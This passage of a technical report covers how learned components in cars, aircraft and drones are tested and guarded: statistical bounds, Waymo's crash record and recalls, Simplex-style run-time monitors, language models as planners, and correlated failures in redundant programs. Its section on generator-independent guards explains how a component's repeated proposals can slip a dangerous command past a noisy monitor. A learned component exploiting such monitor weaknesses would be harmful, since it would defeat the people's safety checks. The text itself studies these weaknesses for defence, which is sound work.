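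The most serious gap is that the procedure starts only from pictures the network classifies correctly. It therefore estimates how often glare or noise makes the network miss a pedestrian it would otherwise have detected, but leaves out pedestrians the network misses even in clean pictures.

The case study describes the procedure but reports no measurements. Still, the procedure has merit for less strict targets. At a limit of one in 1,000, the test needs only 2.3 million samples under Hoeffding's inequality, and outsiders could repeat it without access to the network's weights. The authority would also have to publish the failure rate it accepts, which Levy and Perl say no major regulatory framework for AI currently does.

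### When conditions change

All of these bounds assume that test conditions match service conditions. Suppose a perception system runs for 3 million hours without a failure in a city where it snows 1 percent of the time. This supports a failure rate below one in a million hours in that city. Only 30,000 of those hours were in snow, so the bound for snow is one in 10,000 hours. If the operator moves the same system to a city where it snows 20 percent of the time, the overall bound rises to about one in 50,000 hours, which is 20 times weaker.

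A developer who knows about snow can test more in snow, but cannot plan tests for a condition they have not thought of. Updates cause a similar problem, because a retrained network may make different mistakes, so old test results are weak evidence of how it will perform. Under Levy and Perl's proposal, a certificate becomes invalid when conditions change materially, and a developer must test again after every material update.

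### The crash record of driverless cars

Despite these limits, statistics can provide some useful evidence about driverless taxis, mainly because the comparison is with human drivers, who crash far more often than once in a billion hours. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in more than ten US cities with nobody at the wheel, even though its cars' errors can kill people and no checker can confirm their decisions in traffic.

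In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. For a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the zero-failure formula gives 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would have needed 12.5 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

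In September 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver through the end of June, about the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. This still does not answer their question, because their figure assumes no deaths and a driver that stays the same, while Waymo groups fatal crashes with serious injuries and pools many software releases. On an earlier version of its data page, covering 170.7 million miles, Waymo said it did not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately.

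Less severe crashes are more common and therefore more informative. Companies must report crashes of driverless cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo compares its reported crashes with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same cities, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

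The most important independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, which has not yet been peer-reviewed, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed reports on 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. They excluded about a quarter, mostly because a human was driving, the car was not on a public road or the incident did not count as a crash. For the rest, they ignored damage to expensive sensors and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. This left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

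| Comparison | Outcome | Driverless, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 170.7 million miles to December 2025 | Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | −92% |
| | Any injury | 0.71 | 3.90 | −82% |
| | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.28 | 1.63 | −83% |
| Waymo, over 270 million miles to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | – | – | −95% |
| | Any injury | – | – | −82% |
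| Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million miles to 2024 | Crash worth reporting to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The two human rates in the last comparison and Waymo's injury benchmark measure different things, so the percentages need not agree. Without the correction for missing reports, the human injury-crash rate would be about 2.65, and Waymo's would still be about 73 percent lower.

The results for single cities are less consistent. According to Streetsblog USA (2026), the IIHS researchers found 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show the largest reduction, 90 percent, in San Francisco. One likely reason is that Waymo's weighting by area gives San Francisco a human crash rate almost four times that of Phoenix, while Teoh and colleagues used the rate for the whole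 urban region. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reported an exception in Texas. The overall reduction is therefore more certain than its size.

### Objections to the comparison

The companies themselves write the incident reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the reports of all driverless operators. Among 512 crashes for which the company had named a police agency, the model classified 46 percent as not police-reportable because the written description did not mention the police. Teoh and colleagues also worked mainly from the descriptions, so they may have missed some crashes. Even if they had missed half, Waymo's rate would be 2.56 per million miles, still 37 percent below the human rate.

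Driverless cars are also often empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Jang found no passenger in 52 percent of the driverless crashes. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes Jang compared and 66 percent of the human-driven crashes, and empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of that gap. Empty cars do not fully explain Waymo's advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

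A fairer objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk, tired and distracted people in old cars. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance data partly answer the objection. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars, over 25 million miles, had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models.

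These results cannot be extended to other companies, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate. At Cruise, a former competitor, 35 percent of incidents were worth reporting to the police, compared with 18 or 19 percent at the others. Cruise shut down its programme after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into the car's path.

The record also falls far short of aviation's standard. At 25 miles an hour, 270 million miles is 10.8 million hours. Even with no failures in that time, the record would support a claim of no better than about one failure in 3.6 million hours. If the public wants driverless cars to kill one-hundredth as often as human drivers, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest it might, the cars would need to drive about 27 billion miles without a death to meet the zero-failure formula, 100 times what Waymo has driven.

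Most of the safety evidence for driverless cars came from paying service on public roads, so it does not show that developers can establish safety by testing before deployment. Waymo expanded in stages, from 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million there in 2024. This resembles bootstrapping, but without prior confidence that the system contains no fault. Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, using a separate safety review rather than the crash comparison.

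### Recalls

Waymo has issued at least five recalls since December 2025. These are usually software updates or restrictions on where the cars may drive, which Waymo can apply remotely to its whole fleet.

| Date | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | about 3,000 | Passed school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed down for flooded roads but did not always stop |
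| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed construction zones on freeways |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand |

The figures come from CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) and Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

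Crash statistics would have revealed little about these problems, because most of the incidents ended without a collision. The errors occur in uncommon situations, and a fleet can repeat them while its average crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles had fallen.

The freeway recalls are another example of changed conditions. Waymo began to offer freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and its crash comparisons cover only surface streets. Its managers knew that experience from surface streets would not carry over completely. Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, quotes co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". A software director added that collisions there are more severe and that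 construction and police activity can differ.

By May 2026 Waymo had paused freeway rides because its cars were entering construction zones, which they had done at least 13 times according to the June recall. It resumed the rides in July after making changes, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) describes. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars entered closed lanes in 11 more incidents. In another case, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways until it shows that it has corrected the problem, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides nationwide. When Rivers reported on the recalls at the end of the month, Waymo had fixed how its cars respond to hand signals but was still working on keeping them out of closed lanes.

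Waymo points out that nobody was hurt in these freeway incidents. But 11 harmless incidents are compatible with a chance of injury as high as 24 percent per incident, according to the zero-failure formula for individual events. By the same formula, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with closed zones without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that, after a correction, its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the zones they encounter. It would have to start counting again after any update that changes how the cars respond.

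## Guarding a learned component while it runs

Developers have to repeat much of their testing each time they update a learned component. A run-time guard, a trusted mechanism that monitors the component in operation and overrides it at a set limit, can reduce this work. If the guard keeps the system safe whatever the component does, developers can base the safety argument on the guard and retrain the component without having to rebuild that argument.

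A guard is like the checker for the power dispatch, except that the test it applies depends on the situation. For example, full throttle is safe on an empty road but dangerous ten metres behind a lorry.

### The Simplex architecture

Many guards descend from Simplex, an architecture that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could safely upgrade a control system while it was running. An unverified complex controller, which may be a learned component, normally runs the system. A simpler fallback controller does the job less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe. A monitor, also verified, checks the complex controller's commands and hands control to the fallback when necessary.

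*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides by the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, explains why a run-time guard suits learned components, which nobody can show to be harmless by inspection. A guarded component may still contain unexpected behavior, but that behavior should not affect safety.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety constraint at that moment, and recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from that state on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, an Air Force tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything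 yet, but it is not recoverable.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a switching rule that follows from this definition. In each control cycle, the monitor calculates whether the system would stay safe if the complex controller's command ran for one cycle and the fallback then took over. If so, the command runs. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately. Under this rule, a system that starts in a recoverable state always remains in one, however poor the complex controller is, because accepted commands lead to recoverable states and the fallback keeps the system in them.

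Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance and store them as a region. This makes the check fast, but for complicated systems the calculation may be impossible or may find only a small part of the region. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback during operation and test whether the predicted path avoids every hazard and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill for a car, a circle in clear air for an aircraft, or an orbit at a safe distance for a spacecraft. Hobbs and colleagues point out that simulation handles changing surroundings better, but its predictions become less accurate further into the future. A monitor can allow for this by calculating all the positions a vehicle might reach. The guard in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) switches to a collision-avoiding controller when this set of positions touches an obstacle or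 the corresponding set for another vehicle.

Even the fallback need not be verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes an architecture that checks the fallback's plans during operation instead. In designs of this kind, the fallback proposes a complete plan that ends in a safe condition, and the monitor simulates the plan and stores it if it passes. When a later proposal fails, the system carries out the last stored plan. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 fighters sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions, provided that the aircraft move as the model predicts.

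The monitor itself has to work. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three parts of the design run on one computer, an operating system crash could stop the monitor along with the complex controller.

### A braking guard

Suppose a learned component drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback is to brake at 6 m/s², and 0.5 seconds pass between the monitor's order and the moment the brakes take hold. The car then needs

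speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.5 + 400 / 12 ≈ 43 m

to stop. If the monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, the car covers another 2 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to order braking when the obstacle is less than about 45 metres away, because at the next check it may be too late.

The 2-metre figure is correct only if the car holds its speed. If the learned component is accelerating the car at 3 m/s², the car is slightly faster after one cycle and needs about 46.5 metres in all. The monitor should therefore base its calculation on the command it is about to let through, or on the worst command the car could carry out.

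With that correction, the car would stop in time even if the learned component chose its commands at random. But on ice, where the car may brake at only 2 m/s², stopping takes 10 + 100 = 110 metres, plus 2 for the control cycle. A guard designed for 6 m/s² could command braking with 43 metres left, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 16 m/s, or 59 km/h. The program would have run exactly as specified, but, as at Lac-Mégantic, the description of the environment would be wrong.

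The designers could assume ice at all times, but a car whose sensors reach only 45 metres ahead would then have to drive at no more than about 44 km/h, even on a dry road. Or they could have the car estimate its grip, but then the estimate becomes part of the guard and needs the same assurance as the rest of it. The measured gap is part of the guard too, and if a learned detector supplies it, the guard cannot stop the car for an obstacle the detector misses.

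### Correcting a command

Simplex replaces the learned component's command entirely. A safety filter changes it only as much as necessary, often with the help of a control barrier function. This is a function h of the system's state that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows h to fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

The designer chooses the positive number γ, which sets how late the filter intervenes. For the braking car, ignoring the delay and the control cycle, a suitable function is h = 2 × 6 × gap − speed², which is zero when the car can only just stop. Working out its rate of change turns the condition into a limit on acceleration:

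acceleration ≤ γ × h / (2 × speed) − 6

With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the limits are:

| Gap to the obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 320 | +2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 200 | −1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 80 | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

If the learned component commands +1 m/s² at 60 metres, the filter lets the command through. At 50 metres, it changes the same command to gentle braking at 1 m/s². With γ = 2, the car could still accelerate at 4 m/s² at 50 metres and would have to brake harder later. While h is positive, the limit never requires more than 6 m/s² of braking, which the brakes can always deliver on a dry road. This is essential because a barrier function guarantees nothing if it requires more than the machine can do.

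According to Hobbs and colleagues, filters of this kind intervene more gradually than Simplex but need more computation, and the main difficulty is finding a large enough safe region. They recommend keeping a fallback controller in case the filter finds no acceptable command or an unforeseen disturbance pushes the system out of the safe region.

Shielding applies the same idea to systems that choose from a limited list of actions. Suppose a learned component decides each minute whether to run a pump that raises the water in a tank by 2 centimetres a minute. The tank overflows above 100 centimetres, and the pump keeps running for a minute after it is switched off. At 97 centimetres, the shield removes "run the pump" from the list, because the level could reach 101. The learned component chooses freely among the remaining actions. Researchers also use shields during reinforcement learning,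 so that a component learning by trial and error doesn't have to cause an accident to learn that an action is dangerous.

### Guards in flight

The best-documented guard in flight is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on its F-16 fighters in 2014. Here a human pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The fallback is a single manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). Auto GCAS continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety margin. If the path would touch the terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre and returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear.

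In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers also had to decide how long the system should wait before intervening. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an intervention would not bother an alert pilot if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the manoeuvre could still succeed.

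Hobbs and colleagues give the system's reliability as 98 percent. If this means that it fails once in every 50 times it is needed, it would meet only the lowest integrity level in IEC 61508. Such a system is very valuable for trained pilots, who seldom need it, but a learned controller that flew towards the ground once a month would need a much more reliable guard.

Tests with learned controllers are at an earlier stage. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analysed the hazards of a planned test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another. The guard would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a boundary, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over. The plan limited flights to daytime and two aircraft, and required simulating every scenario first. It also included tests of the guard with a scripted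 controller in place of the network. A scripted controller is useful because it can head straight for the limit, which a well-trained network might rarely do.

*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used drones to demonstrate neural controllers on a task meant for spacecraft. The controllers were trained by reinforcement learning and combined with a guard. Such a demonstration can show that the parts work together on real hardware, but it can't establish a low failure rate. At NASA, Ancel (2024) described flight tests of a drone whose safety functions run independently of its unassured autopilot. The drone carries out emergency actions automatically or through the pilot. Separating the safety functions from the autopilot addresses the weakness of a guard that shares a computer with the component it guards.

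### When developers can replace the learned component

The argument for Simplex assumes that the monitor knows the system's state exactly and tests one command at a time. Both assumptions are doubtful for modern learned components. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) worked out when a guard's safety argument still holds if the component it guards is replaced, even by one designed to cause an accident.

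Their main warning is that retries can make a monitor more likely to accept a dangerous command. Suppose a monitor uses noisy measurements and wrongly accepts 5 percent of dangerous commands. If a planner proposes ten dangerous commands in turn and the errors are independent, the probability that the monitor accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. With 50 proposals it is 92 percent. Retries don't raise the probability if the monitor's errors always occur together, but the designers would have to prove that they do.

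Wan and colleagues conclude that the monitor has to control a different probability, namely that the whole set of commands it would accept contains a dangerous one. They also require that the learned component has no other way to reach the motors or brakes, and that a separate argument shows that the fallback works whenever the guard may use it. The guard must not relax its test on the component's word, for example when the component reports high confidence. Under these conditions, the probability of breaking the safety requirement during a mission is at most

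Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η

Here Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the guard's range of possible states, ε is the probability of an error in each acceptance test, and η is the probability that the argument for the fallback fails. The learned component does not appear in this sum, so developers can replace it without changing the limit.

The ε terms add up quickly. At ten tests a second, an error probability of one in a million per test becomes 0.036 an hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed calculation without random sampling, which makes the ε terms zero. It accepts a command only if the command is safe in every state the guard considers possible. Engineers also have to calculate that range of states correctly. If the state consists of 13 quantities, each with an independent 95 percent confidence interval, all 13 intervals contain the true values only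 51 percent of the time.

The value of η is hard to establish because it has to hold for every possible component, including one that triggers the fallback as often as it can. As with a plant's shutdown function, engineers who replace a component therefore still need to know how often the new one triggers the guard, unless they can show that the fallback works however often it is used.

A second result concerns what no guard can do. Suppose a car's sensors give the same readings on ice and on a wet road with good grip. An obstacle is 60 metres ahead, and continuing at 20 m/s is safe on the wet road but not on ice. A guard that allows this 99 percent of the time on the wet road also allows it 99 percent of the time on ice. If the readings differ somewhat, the guard can do a little better. Wan and colleagues show that

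α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the probability of accepting a dangerous set of commands on ice, β is the probability of refusing the safe command on the wet road, and δ measures how different the readings are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). With δ = 0.3 and a 1 percent limit on α, the guard can allow the car to continue on the wet road at most 31 percent of the time.

Designers can keep the car off ice by not letting it drive in frost, restrict it to commands that are safe whether or not the road is icy, or engage the fallback. The fallback has to start early, because at 60 metres the car can no longer stop in time on ice.

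The paper is a draft with proofs but no experiments. It leaves open how to calculate which commands are safe, which is the hardest part for a real machine. Its conditions are still useful as questions for anyone who claims that a guard makes retesting unnecessary.

### A guard that uses learned outputs

Safety standards generally keep unverified machine-learning outputs out of safety functions, which can make a guard very cautious. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) asked which learned outputs a guard could use without losing its guarantee.

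Perception Simplex, a design that later work built on, protects a car when its learned detector misses an obstacle. Its guard uses lidar and a conventional geometric method, which provably detects any obstacle above a minimum height that increases with distance. This guarantee gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the guard has no information about where the lanes are, so it may brake hard for something in the next lane.

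Synergistic Simplex gives the guard the lane boundaries found by the learned system. The guard still brakes fully for obstacles in the car's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores those further away. It may use a learned output only if that output neither feeds into the obstacle detector nor depends on it. If the output fed into the detector, one fault could corrupt both the detector and the guard meant to catch its errors. Bansal and colleagues also exclude outputs that depend on the detector, because their analysis doesn't cover the resulting loops.

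Instead of overriding a dangerous plan at once, the guard can send the obstacle's position back to the learned planner and request a new plan. It brakes only if the new plan is also dangerous.

The guarantee covers a failure of the learned obstacle detector alone. It assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still, although Bansal and colleagues argue that it also holds for obstacles moving away from the car. It gives no protection if lane detection fails too. They tested the design in the CARLA driving simulator, with clear weather, no traffic and a deliberate fault that made the learned driver ignore an obstacle, in ten runs for each case:

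| | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle in own lane: routes finished | Obstacle in next lane: collisions | Obstacle in next lane: routes finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Neither guarded car finished a route with an obstacle in its own lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. In another simulator, nuPlan, the guard could send the obstacle's position to the planner, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both links in one system.

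The increase from one finished route to seven is substantial, but the safety guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. One neural network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar, so a single cause such as glare could corrupt both outputs. Under Bansal and colleagues' formulas, Synergistic Simplex can be riskier than Perception Simplex when both outputs are wrong, though no riskier than the learned driver alone. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, like one with broken brakes. But a momentary lane error that would hardly affect the steering could make the guard ignore an obstacle straight ahead. Engineers would need to measure how often the two outputs fail together before relying on this design.

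### Language models as planners

A language model can turn an instruction such as "inspect the north side of the plant" into a series of steps for a robot or drone. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such models as assistants that never control the machine directly. Other software would turn the sensor data into an explicit description of objects and their positions, which could also mark things as unknown. Conventional tools would check the model's proposals against this description, and a Simplex guard would monitor the machine.

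The proposal is sound in principle, but the paper sets out a research agenda and cannot show how well the arrangement works. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the connection between the description and the physical world is a weak point. A plan can be correct for every object in the description and still make a robot collide with an object the description omits.

The warning about retries also applies to language models, because developers often let them propose several plans and use the first that passes. Language models may also be slow. If a model takes two seconds to answer, a car at 20 m/s travels 40 metres before the answer arrives, so a faster controller has to drive the car and the guard has to check that controller's commands.

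Guards at several levels can help. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone with separate guards for its stability, guidance, route and mission tasks. A language model would propose the tasks, and the lower guards would still prevent a crash if a bad task got through. But each guard needs a criterion, and some criteria are hard to specify. It is much harder to specify that a robot shouldn't hand a child a cup of boiling water than to specify how fast its arm may move near a person. For errors like handing over the cup, a guard offers no more protection than a checker does for a task with an open solution set.

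### What a guard costs

Guards have to be cautious because the monitor must allow for all unknowns. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), designers can do most of the calculation in advance, which allows a smaller onboard computer but makes the guard more restrictive, or do more of it during operation, which requires a faster computer.

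Frequent switching is another problem. If a guard returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the learned component may head straight back to the limit. A car could then alternate between accelerating and braking ten times a second, which wears out parts and frightens passengers. Auto GCAS avoids this by keeping control until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground. According to Hobbs and colleagues, filters that change commands gradually should also help, but the 2026 paper on safe regions lists rapid switching among the drawbacks of filters and favors Simplex for small computers. Engineers should probably test for rapid switching with either design.

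People may switch off a guard that intervenes needlessly. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Its designers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Pilots can choose a smaller safety margin for low flying or turn the system off.

The most serious problem arises when the fallback is dangerous. Braking to a standstill may be safe on a city street but dangerous on a freeway with a lorry close behind. A guard with several fallbacks has to choose between them. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted area. A guard that deals with the most urgent danger first will pull up and may then cross the boundary. A guard that accounts for both dangers together could find a better manoeuvre, but it costs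 much more to develop.

Auto GCAS must not intervene when a system it depends on has failed, when the aircraft is too slow or its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or during landing or refuelling in the air. A pilot can take responsibility in these situations, but a learned controller would need another guard while landing the aircraft.

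## When no automatic check exists: redundancy, operating limits and human supervision

Auto GCAS can keep a fighter from hitting the ground because it has a stored map of the terrain, but a car can't rely on a stored map to avoid pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers can use conventional methods to assure a guard that only has to keep a drone inside a fixed block of airspace, because an ordinary navigation system measures the drone's position. A guard for a car has to perceive the road, which usually takes machine learning, so it may miss the same pedestrians as the component it guards.

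A guard can work without machine learning if it has a simpler task. For example, many cars brake automatically when a sensor detects something straight ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which such systems had some effect against rear-end collisions but none against side collisions at intersections.

Engineers have four main substitutes for an automatic check: adding more detectors, restricting the conditions in which the system operates, having the component estimate its own reliability, and having a person supervise. All four help, but usually less than a simple calculation suggests.

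### Redundancy and shared misses

Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either reports one. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases (0.001 × 0.001). If each detector also misses a tenth of the pedestrians the other misses, both fail about once in 10,000 cases (0.001 × 0.1), 100 times as often. A third detector doesn't help in those cases if it misses the same pedestrians.

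| Share of misses in common | Two detectors both miss | Three detectors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 500,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | about 1 in 90,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once, even if they don't share a defect. Suppose there is fog 1 percent of the time, and each of two detectors misses one pedestrian in ten in fog and one in 10,000 otherwise. Each then misses about one in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses in fog are independent of each other, both detectors miss the same pedestrian one time in 100 in fog, or about one in 10,000 overall. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends against ignoring such influences or guessing at them, and points to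 Bayesian networks, which include them explicitly in the calculation.

The rule for combining the detectors' outputs also matters. A car that brakes when either of two detectors reports a pedestrian will brake for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both agree, it will miss every pedestrian that either one misses. A compromise between these rules is to use three detectors and brake when at least two report a pedestrian.

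Disagreement between redundant programs is most useful where the system has a safe state. Railway signalling around Gothenburg in Sweden used two separately written programs, and the signals turned red if their results differed. A train can wait at a red signal, so an error was dangerous only if both programs made it.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The Gothenburg example comes from the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported on 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the task with each other and accepted a program only after it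 passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. It actually happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

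About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as if it is 0. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. The student with the most experience of real-time systems wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

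Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, and they concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says they misdescribed it. A follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that minor differences in how the teams work would do little to reduce the shared faults.

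AI programming tools have made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five tools with 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles can differ.

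Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per program to 131 per group, when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three. More than half of the 387 came from a single program that failed 10,469 times, while no group failed more than 419 times. About 68 percent of the groups never failed. The rest averaged 416 failures, close to the maximum, so voting had removed the individual mistakes but barely reduced the failures caused by a shared one.

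*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring this by dividing the gain that voting delivers by the gain expected if failures were independent. This ratio is useful for comparing designs but can be misleading when the target is strict. For example, the two detectors that share a tenth of their misses reduce missed pedestrians from 1,000 in a million to about 100, whereas independent detectors would reduce them to 1. That is 90 percent of the expected gain, but about 100 times as many missed pedestrians as the designers expected.

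### Neural networks and sensors

Neural networks also share errors. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran seven object detectors on 2,000 pictures from a driving simulator. They counted a detector as wrong if it missed an object or reported one that was not there. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, which are from the same family, were both wrong on 14.5 percent of objects, although independent errors would give at most 3.6 percent. FCOS and SSD, which have less in common, were both wrong on 7.1 percent, against at most 3.9 percent. In a combination of five different detectors, all five were wrong on 4.4 percent of objects, against well under 0.1 percent if their errors were independent.

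These figures assume that the system always relies on the right detector, so they are the best possible results. The gain was smaller with real voting rules. On a standard score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false detections, the best single detector reached 0.588 and a vote among four reached 0.609. Adding pictures from cameras mounted up to 60 centimetres to the side lowered the score under every voting rule, partly because those cameras had a different view of the objects. Because the pictures were simulated and the error rates were high, none of these numbers would apply to a real car, but there is little reason to expect better detectors to make independent errors.

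Developers have a strong motive to assume that redundant detectors fail independently, because they could then do much less testing. Showing directly that a system misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million takes about 3 million cases without a miss. If two detectors fail independently, it is enough to show that each misses fewer than one in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 cases each. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) describes experiments on whether developers can rely on this shortcut. The networks' errors remained correlated even after training meant to make them independent. Giving each network a different simulated sensor reduced the correlation more, but not enough to justify the shortcut. Testing for independence doesn't solve the problem either, as Butler and Finelli of NASA found for flight software in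 *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They also judged the other arguments for independence too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

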